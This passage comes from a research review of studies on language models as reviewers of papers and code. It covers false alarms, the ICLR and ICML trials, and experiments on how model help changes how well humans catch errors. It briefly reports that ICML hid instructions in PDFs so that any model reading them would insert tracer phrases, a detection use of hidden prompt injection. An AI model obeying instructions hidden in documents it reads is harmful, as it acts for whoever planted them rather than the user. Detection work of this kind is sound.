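| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 12.9 |

*Results for 1,000 papers, with a recall of 80%, false alarms on 20% of sound papers and half an hour per alert.*

Even 12.9 hours is far less than reading everything would take. An editor who read all 1,000 papers for two hours each and found three of the ten flaws would spend 667 hours per flaw found. Alerts become a problem when they take up time that a reviewer would otherwise have spent reading. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 returned about 51 findings per paper. Checking them at half an hour each would take more than 25 hours, far longer than reviewers normally spend on a paper.

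Serious flaws may also be getting rarer, at least in mathematics. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which the mathematician Tim Gehrunger and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that some authors had already used AI to find and fix errors, though errors in AI-written arguments may also be harder for models to detect. The lower figure comes from just two papers, but if the share of flawed papers really fell from 6% to 1.5%, the checking time in the example would rise from 2.5 to 8.7 hours per flaw.

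When a journal checks a paper with the same model that the authors used, the authors have already fixed many of the errors that the model can find. Most of the journal's alerts may therefore be false alarms that the authors have already seen and rejected. The alerts would also include any true findings that the authors rejected by mistake.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

The Correctness Checker built by Bianchi and colleagues had a precision of 83.2%, much better than the 31% in the example. But that figure includes small mistakes, which are far more common than serious flaws. When the team ran the checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, so an editor could not decide which papers to examine based on whether a paper was flagged.

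The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Mathematics accounted for 54.0% of them, the running text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and cross-references for 5.3%. The average rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the increase, since the NeurIPS count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But people verified only a small sample of these findings, and Bianchi and colleagues give a single precision figure for all years, so part of the increase could come from more false alarms in newer papers.

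The sample that people verified came from 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, so the checker's precision may differ on other papers. A reader who wants only the 86 mistakes that the experts rated as potentially substantive must check all 316 findings, or nearly four findings for each such mistake. Checking only the findings that the checker itself labeled potentially substantive would reduce this work, but would miss 24 of the 86.

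Some false alarms take much less time to dismiss than others. The software that converted one paper from PDF to text dropped a square root, and the language-model checker flagged the resulting formula. Bianchi and colleagues found such conversion errors fairly easy to recognise. Another paper used the letter Z for a probability vector, which is unusual, and the checker treated Z as something else. A person has to look up the definition of Z in the paper to dismiss that false alarm.

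Mathematical findings may be the least reliable as well as the slowest to check. On preprints without planted errors, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that false alarms made up less than 10% of findings for most of the 12 systems. The pooled rate for mathematical findings was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general problems such as inconsistencies between methods and results. Software and models judged the findings, and the study did not count ambiguous ones as false, so people might arrive at different rates.

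The false-alarm rate can also be misleading without the number of findings. On the machine-learning preprints, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's findings from 131 to 69 and its false alarms from 12 to 9. The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%, although people had fewer false alarms to check. The reverse happened in Guo's comparison of two Claude Opus versions. The text of the reviewed papers contradicted 5% of the newer version's criticisms and 8% of the older one's, but the newer version made more than twice as many criticisms. That works out to about 1.4 contradicted criticisms per paper for the newer version and 1.0 for the older one.

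### Harsh verdicts on published articles

An editor may treat a model's recommendation of major revision or rejection as an alert. In Hamroun's test on published articles, about three quarters of the models' reviews would have raised such an alert, and one model would have raised it for every article. A model that flags every paper doesn't help an editor choose which ones to check.

Despite this harshness, the models missed many flaws. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of them.

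A harsh review of a published article is not always a false alarm, because published articles contain mistakes. Human reviews are often harsh too. In the cardiology journal's comparison, *AI as a peer reviewer*, all 41 model reviews recommended major revision or rejection, as did 66 of the 77 human reviews.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gives stronger evidence of false alarms. When asked whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors", the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B flagged 58% to 95% of the articles, depending on the journal. Gemma 3 27B, also open-weight, flagged nearly all of them. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, and both were too complex to settle. If the 30 are typical, at most about one in 15 alerts was correct.

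Newer models can still reject excellent work. Guo had four of them review award-winning papers from leading conferences. Of the 12 papers that all four reviewed without recognising them, six got a rating on the reject side from every model.

Other models hardly ever object. *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about as many as human reviewers had (roughly 67%), while the other four accepted more than 98%. An editor therefore has to know how often a model objects before interpreting its objections.

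Comparisons with human reviews can also make models look less precise than they are. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) examined 20 computer-architecture submissions and found that the model added many comments that no human reviewer had made. Many of these may be valid concerns.

### Correct programs that models reject

False alarms are easier to identify in code, because tests can show whether a program works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether a solution met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

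| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

*Share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from Jin and Chen.*

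All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no buggy HumanEval programs, down from four, but it rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43.

Jin and Chen think that such prompts push models towards finding fault. Under the longest prompt, models had to give an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no, which may have suggested that a fault was expected. In nearly half of the explanations for false rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then gave an explanation that supported it.

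Most of these models are old, but some newer ones also raise false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a circuit-description language. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy one. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. They misapplied Verilog's rules, flagged legal syntax as wrong and invented requirements, such as ones about timing.

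A slightly higher recall can come with far more false alarms. GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%, but GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs and Haiku only 1.8%. If one design in ten had a bug, GPT-4.1's precision would be 16% and Haiku's 86%. At half an hour per alert, engineers would spend 3.2 hours per bug found with GPT-4.1 and 0.6 hours with Haiku. Haiku's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only two wrongly rejected designs, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance.

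In the standard prompt, Mahmud asked for a verdict and then a reason. Asking for the reason first and telling the model to trace the circuit step by step together raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms. When Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on these models, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points, while the tracing instruction alone lowered it by about 1 point.

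A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. For example, Gemma 4 labeled a circuit correct and then wrote that the circuit computed the wrong function. Jin and Chen also prompted for the verdict first, which may be why the explanations helped so little. Models that already produced long reasoning before answering gained little from Mahmud's change.

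Asking the same model again does not help much. Mahmud had three models judge each design five times and took the majority verdict, but accuracy did not improve because the models nearly always repeated their answers. Jin and Chen had more success by running both the program and the model's proposed fix against tests.

### Dismissed findings and needless changes

After many false alarms, people may start to dismiss findings without checking them, which can be sensible. If finding a serious flaw is worth ten hours of an editor's time, the alerts in the first example are worth checking when one paper in ten is flawed, but not when one in a hundred is.

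When reviewers dismiss alerts, they also lose some true findings. Suppose a reviewer finds 30% of errors when working alone. With a model that has 80% recall, the same reviewer finds only 10% of the errors that the model misses. By the earlier formula, the reviewer will find fewer errors with the model than without it if they accept less than 35% of its true findings.

A reviewer can also flag a real bug but explain it incorrectly. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs in Mahmud's test, but identified the actual defect in only 41%. An engineer who sees that the stated reason is wrong and moves on dismisses a real bug. Across all 12 models, 94% of the explanations for correctly flagged bugs named the real defect, so this is mainly a problem with weaker models. Mahmud warns that engineers will eventually ignore a reviewer that often rejects correct code, but did not observe engineers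 using the models.

Other people may accept a false alarm and change work that was fine. Some journal authors will find it easier to add an analysis than to argue with a mistaken criticism. Authors ran new experiments because of Google's Paper Assistant Tool, but the ICML survey does not show how many of those experiments were necessary.

Needless changes can also introduce errors. Jin and Chen call it over-repair when a proposed fix breaks a working program. Even when a reviewer finds a real mistake, its suggested correction may be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues checked 207 corrections that their tool proposed for confirmed mistakes, and 50 of them were wrong or inadequate.

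Suppose authors in the first example act on half of the false alerts, and one in ten of these changes introduces a serious flaw. If 10% of the papers were flawed to begin with, the changes add nine flaws, while the model finds 80. If only 1% were flawed, the changes add about ten flaws and the model finds eight, so the papers end up with more flaws than before, even if the authors correct all eight.

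## How model help changes human reviews of papers

What reviewers do with a model's findings determines how much the true ones help and the false alarms harm. Two AI conferences have run randomised trials of model help during real peer review. At ICLR 2025, reviewers got a model's comments on the reviews they had just written. At ICML 2026, some reviewers were banned from using language models, while others could use them for a few tasks. In both trials, model help made reviews slightly longer and had little or no effect on scores and acceptance decisions.

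### How common model-written reviews are

Many reviewers already use models outside of any trial. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and imitations by a DeepSeek model. The detector flagged 0.1% of a sample of ICLR reviews from 2022, 7.3% from 2024 and 20.0% from 2025. At *Nature Communications*, the flagged share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025.

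*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector. The similar figures for 2025 and 2026 don't show that AI use has levelled off, because they come from different detectors.

Both detectors flagged almost none of the reviews written before ChatGPT, so they rarely mistake purely human text for a model's. They may do worse on mixed text. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled human reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. The organisers of ICLR (2026) therefore didn't punish reviewers just because a detector had flagged their reviews. They ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely generated,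 but left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI.

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that attention to originality and replicability had declined in reviews, more clearly in model-assisted ones. But reviewers who use a model may differ from those who don't. They may be busier, for example, or know less about the paper's topic. A trial avoids this problem by assigning model help at random.

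### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly split ICLR's submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get LLM feedback. This assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and 22,364 to serve as controls.

The system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, not on the papers. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

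Five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with different instructions produced the feedback. Two independently read the paper and the review and drafted comments. A third merged the two lists, and a fourth removed comments that were wrong, unclear or nitpicking. The fifth paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review it concerned.

Model-run reliability tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the whole process ran again, and after a second failure the reviewer got none. The fourth model, not these tests, checked whether the feedback was right about the paper. Feedback went to 18,946 reviews, usually three or four comments each. Another 2,692 didn't need any, and 829 had feedback that failed the tests.

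Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, while 9.4% of the control group revised theirs unprompted. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group, so the offer of feedback added about 14 words. About 16% of the feedback group never received any, so the effect on those who did was about 17 words. Revised reviews grew by 80 words, but this overstates the effect of feedback because people who revise may be more diligent anyway.

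Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare 100 reviews revised after model feedback with the originals, without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the model's suggestions. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, by Zou and Thakkar, reports the 89% without this condition, which makes the feedback look more effective than it was. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not revise their reviews.

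The feedback had a small effect on the discussion between authors and reviewers. Authors wrote 6% longer responses to reviews in the feedback group, and the reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others. A rough 95% interval for this difference is −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a small effect on acceptance.

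The feedback sometimes corrected a reviewer's mistake. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because the system had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Most of the feedback asked reviewers to make a criticism more specific, so the trial mainly shows how people respond to advice on wording.

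### What ICLR reviewers made of the feedback

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewers gave the AI feedback an average of 4.2 for usefulness, barely above neutral, and 3.9 for constructiveness. They did not generally feel less accountable for their reviews.

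Of the reviewers who answered the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise their reviews, but only 57% did. That is still more than twice the rate in the trial, probably because people interested in the tool were more likely to respond. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

Reviewers who revised their reviews mostly added explanations or clarified their wording. One described making "some language changes, but not my decisions". This fits AAAI's survey, where few reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Several interviewees found the advice too generic. One had asked the authors for an additional experiment and explained why, and the system suggested asking them why they hadn't run it.

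The interviewees wanted help with harder parts of reviewing, such as finding earlier work that a paper repeats or understanding results from an unfamiliar field. One suggested that a model check reviewers' claims for the area chairs, who are often too busy to tell valid criticisms from baseless ones. Such help could affect how many errors people catch, but it would also give the model more influence over their judgement.

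### A ban and a limited permission at ICML 2026

In 2026, ICML had two rules on reviewers' use of language models. One banned them at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The other let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

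Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of papers. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the limited permission.

| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
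| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

*Results of the comparison between papers, from Kim and colleagues.*

Only length and quality clearly differed. The gap in quality was small, and it halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information. The area chairs at ICML may also have rated reviews higher for being longer.

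Kim and colleagues also randomised reviewers who had said that either rule was fine, placing 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the limited permission. They compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. Reviews under the limited permission were 199 characters longer but not measurably better or worse. The quality scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from 0.067 lower to 0.071 higher.

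### How broken rules dilute the comparison

Many reviewers said in an anonymous survey after the conference that they had broken the rules. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2%), drafting an outline or parts of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Reviewers who explained their forbidden use often blamed their workload or said that the boundaries were unclear.

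When people under a ban use models anyway, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference shrinks. Let $p$ be the share of reviewers who use a model under the limited permission and $q$ the share who do so under the ban. If using a model changes an outcome by $d$ on average, the trial will show a difference of about

$$D = (p-q)\,d$$

so the effect of actually using a model is $d = D/(p-q)$. This assumes that the people who break the ban respond to model help in the same way as everyone else. The correction depends heavily on how one measures use:

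| Sign of model use | Under the ban | Under the limited permission | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69.0 |
| Pangram did not class the review as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
| Review contained ICML's hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% | about 1.4 |

*Three measures of model use at ICML 2026, from Kim and colleagues. The second row covers only the randomised reviewers.*

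To catch reviewers who used models despite the ban on doing so, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs that told any model reading them to include two specific phrases in its answer. This method detects only reviewers who upload the PDF and leave the phrases in their review, so it misses most use. ICML still rejected 497 submissions by 398 reviewers it caught this way.

If the survey measured use accurately, dividing the interval for scores by 0.69 shows that using a model moves a reviewer's score by no more than about 0.1 points on average. If Pangram's figures are more accurate, the limit is about half a point, which could matter for a borderline paper. Pangram cannot detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper, while the survey relied on volunteers and excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught. The real gap in use is probably between the two estimates.

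Papers under the limited permission could also have reviewers who worked under the ban, which further dilutes the comparison between papers. Kim and colleagues point out that the rules did change behaviour, so non-compliance alone cannot explain the near-zero results. The trial is therefore good evidence that this choice of rules made little difference to ICML's decisions. It is weaker evidence about how models affect a reviewer's judgement, and it doesn't test the effect of giving every reviewer a list of possible errors.

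This may also be why the trial found no rise in scores, although Russo and colleagues linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores at ICLR 2024. A reviewer who lets a model write the whole review may give a different score from one who only asks it to explain a theorem.

### How carefully reviewers say they check

Of 656 respondents who had used a model in reviewing for ICML, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. 76.3% said the model had saved them time, 76.2% said it had improved their review, and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluation.

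A reviewer can save time and still check carefully when a model has only polished a sentence, but this is harder when the model has assessed a proof. Among reviewers under the limited permission, 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade. Some non-users had avoided models because they wanted to form their own opinion, and one user admitted that a model may have influenced their final judgement.

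The survey answers may be too favourable. Reviewers who had won ICML's top award made up 41% of the reviewers in the survey but only 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work by Shah that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

Even if the survey answers are accurate, they cover only how reviewers treat the model's findings. Checking those findings can protect against false alarms, but it does not reveal errors that the model failed to mention. The survey therefore does not measure $h'$, the reviewers' recall on the errors the model missed.

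### Errors that neither trial counted

Neither trial planted errors in papers, so neither shows whether model help led reviewers to catch more errors or fewer. At ICLR, the researchers judged whether a revised review was better than the original. At ICML, area chairs rated the reviews without a list of known errors to check them against.

The stable scores do not settle the matter either. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious flaw, and model help raises the share of reviewers who notice it from 30% to 50%. If a reviewer who notices the flaw lowers the score by two points, the average score falls by only

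$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 0.04$$

points. That is within the interval from ICML's comparison between reviewers. If model help instead reduced the share who noticed from 50% to 30%, the average score would rise by 0.04 points, which is also within the interval. The trial could therefore have missed a large improvement or a large decline in error detection.

A trial with planted errors would need about 350 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 30% to 40%, assuming one planted error per paper and that all reviewers follow their group's rule on model use. If model use differed by 69 percentage points between the groups, as in the ICML survey, the trial would need about 750 reviews per group. If the difference were only the 12.8 points that Pangram found, it would need about 22,000. These figures assume that reviews are independent, so a trial with many reviews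 of the same few papers would have to be larger.

Planting errors in real submissions without harming authors or readers is harder. Shah's team avoided this problem by writing its own paper. So far, most studies that count the errors people find with a model's help have looked at code and data analysis.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS can study actual use more closely because it provides the model through the website where reviewers submit their reviews. The organisers randomly assign participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work without help, with a model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. The same person can therefore review one paper with help and another without it, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the help from differences between reviewers. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

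The experiment logs every message between reviewers and the model. Researchers could use these logs to see whether reviewers question the model's claims or copy them into their reviews. If experts judged which of the model's findings were correct, researchers could estimate the share of correct findings that reviewers accept. They could also examine whether reviewers who start with the model's suggestions raise fewer points of their own, which would suggest anchoring.

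The comparison between the two kinds of guidance should be especially useful to conferences, which can change their instructions much more easily than they can enforce a ban. If structured guidance led reviewers to question the model more often, other conferences could copy that guidance.

However, the logs cover only the NeurIPS tool. A reviewer assigned to work without help can still open ChatGPT in another window, and one who has the tool may never use it. Both would make the two groups more alike, as at ICML. Reviewers may also pick up habits from the model, such as checking sample sizes, and apply them to papers they review without help, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

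The participants are volunteers, and so are the submitting authors, who may be more confident in their work than most. The published design doesn't mention planted errors. The experiment can show how reviewers use a model and whether area chairs prefer the resulting reviews, but it can't show how many errors reviewers missed unless NeurIPS plants some or experts later search the same papers for mistakes.

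## How model help changes human checking of code and data analysis

Unlike the conference trials, experiments on code and data analysis have compared how many errors people find with and without a model. The three most informative experiments used versions of GPT-4. Two took place in 2024, and the third by the middle of that year. In one, people with a model found fewer serious errors than people without one. In another they found about as many, and in the third more.

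### 288 researchers recheck published studies

The largest experiment is the one that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, rechecked published studies in economics, political science and psychology. The organisers randomly formed 103 teams, usually of three people, and then randomly gave each team one of three ways of working:

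- **Human-only** teams could not use any AI tool.
- **AI-assisted** teams did the work themselves and could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- **AI-led** teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They could not read the paper, the code or the data, and could only run code that ChatGPT gave them. The organisers relied on their honesty.

Each team received a paper and its replication package, the code and data published with it. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for errors in the code and data, and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds under a different reasonable choice. The organisers already knew of coding errors in all the papers but had not made them public. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

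| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, if successful | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

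*Average results per group, from Brodeur and colleagues.*

AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams at reproducing results and at robustness checks, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur and colleagues also compared the groups after adjusting for differences such as team size, event, software and academic seniority:

| Difference from human-only teams | AI-assisted | AI-led |
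|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor errors found | +0.31 (−0.46 to +1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to +0.37) |
| Share of known errors found (percentage points) | −4.2 (−13.7 to +5.3) | −15.1 (−23.6 to −6.5) |
| False alarms | −0.36 (−0.97 to +0.26) | +0.22 (−0.72 to +1.16) |

*Adjusted differences with 95% intervals, from Brodeur and colleagues.*

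The 2025 working paper *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* reported that human-only teams found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A few human-only teams found many errors and raised the average, and the unadjusted difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group, so the gap may depend partly on the software or on the papers checked with it.

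For errors the organisers already knew about, the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams nearly disappears. Working back from the reported averages, human-only teams found roughly 22% of these errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. Human-only teams may have found more major errors that were not on the organisers' list, or AI-assisted teams may have made up for missing major errors by finding minor ones.

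### How far the 2024 models date the result

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main models in 2024. ChatGPT could run Python, but the teams worked in Stata or R, so it could not run the original code directly. Newer coding agents can run Stata and R code themselves, so the 37% for AI-led teams does not represent current tools. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues have tested two of these agents on 221 reproduction tasks.

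The result for AI-assisted teams may be less outdated, because it also depends on how people behave when they have a model. People may still search less carefully with a 2026 model, but that would do less harm because the model would find more of the errors.

The incentives were also unusual, because every participant became a co-author however well their team did. This gave them little reason to keep looking for errors late in the day. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people in the human-only teams may have worked harder because they had a professional stake in the outcome, while the other teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT.

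### Professional developers with a ChatGPT review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs, and the developers wrote 72 reviews, split equally between three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

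| Measure | No review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

*Results by starting point, from Tufano and colleagues.*

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues, and developers who started from them ended up with only slightly more. They kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's findings. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

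With GPT-4's review, the developers reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly less serious. Two other developers rated the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues had an average severity of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the additional issues that people found on their own and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional issues. In one comment, GPT-4 suggested explaining code that was already fairly clear. In another program, it missed that a function for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers was using base 8.

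Most of the planted issues were matters such as duplicated code or poor documentation rather than bugs, although the study's result is often described as no gain on high-severity issues. Only 22% of the planted issues in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs affected what the program did. The sample was also small. If developers working alone find 50% of the issues, the study's margin of error allows for anything between 33% and 66% with GPT-4's review, so the review could still bring a useful gain or a harmful loss.

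### OpenAI's bug-finding critic

The most encouraging early result came from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

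The researchers then had contractors review code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. People working with CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than people working alone, and did about as well as CriticGPT by itself. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone.

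The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They therefore mostly filtered its comments, which improved precision but not recall. If they had searched as thoroughly as people working alone, a contractor and CriticGPT together should have found more problems than CriticGPT alone, unless CriticGPT had already found nearly everything the contractor could.

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study had less to gain from model help than OpenAI's contractors did, because they found 50% of the planted issues alone and GPT-4 found 42%. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the model, and that the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the relevant Python libraries. The code in the CriticGPT test was short, so the test did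 not include bugs spread over many files.

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data that a contractor had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without a critique, second contractors found a serious problem in only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

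### Why people might search less well

Anchoring has the most direct support. The developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code between them, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the comments of developers who had GPT-4's review overlapped more. If two people review a change with the same model report, the second may add less than usual.

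Some of this overlap is automatic, because people who keep the same comments will mark the same lines even if they read everything else carefully. The number of issues people added themselves is a better sign of how much they searched. Developers given GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, including 7.1 from the review, so they clearly kept searching and added about 4.7 of their own. Developers working alone found 7.7. Part of that difference is also automatic, since nobody needs to add an issue that is already on the list.

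Time spent on the model is a weaker explanation. AI-led teams took more than twice as long as human-only teams to reproduce results, and in focus groups they complained of "prompt fatigue" and long debugging loops. But AI-assisted teams, which had seven hours, were only 11 minutes slower than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be chance. AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts also found more errors, although this difference was not statistically significant. If prompting had used up the time for finding errors, those teams would more likely have found fewer.

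Checking a model's findings takes time in ordinary code review. Even developers with the complete review, which had no false alarms, spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those working alone. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that code changes took longer to complete at a company that introduced an automated reviewer. Programmers may have spent the extra time usefully, fixing the problems the reviewer raised.

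**Trust in silence** means that people skip code because the model has not flagged it. None of these experiments isolates this effect. GPT-4 reported no issues in one Python program that contained four planted ones, which would be an ideal test, but only about two people per condition reviewed each program. People were hardly more confident with GPT-4's review than without it, which suggests that its silence did not reassure them. This is only weak evidence against trust in silence, since people can skip code without feeling surer of their review.

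People may also accept a model's findings without fully checking them. One of the scientists who rated AI reviews for Kim, Yoon and colleagues thought a criticism of some code seemed correct, but admitted not having read all of it. Accepting findings this way would let false alarms through but would not make people miss errors elsewhere.

Over several years, checking less carefully could also make people worse at checking. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what programmers write about reviewing, describes a feedback loop in which large amounts of AI-written code lead to shallower reviews, from which reviewers learn less about the code and about reviewing. Others expect the opposite, because reading AI-written code could train people to spot subtle bugs. These are opinions, and the 2024 experiments were too short to test them.

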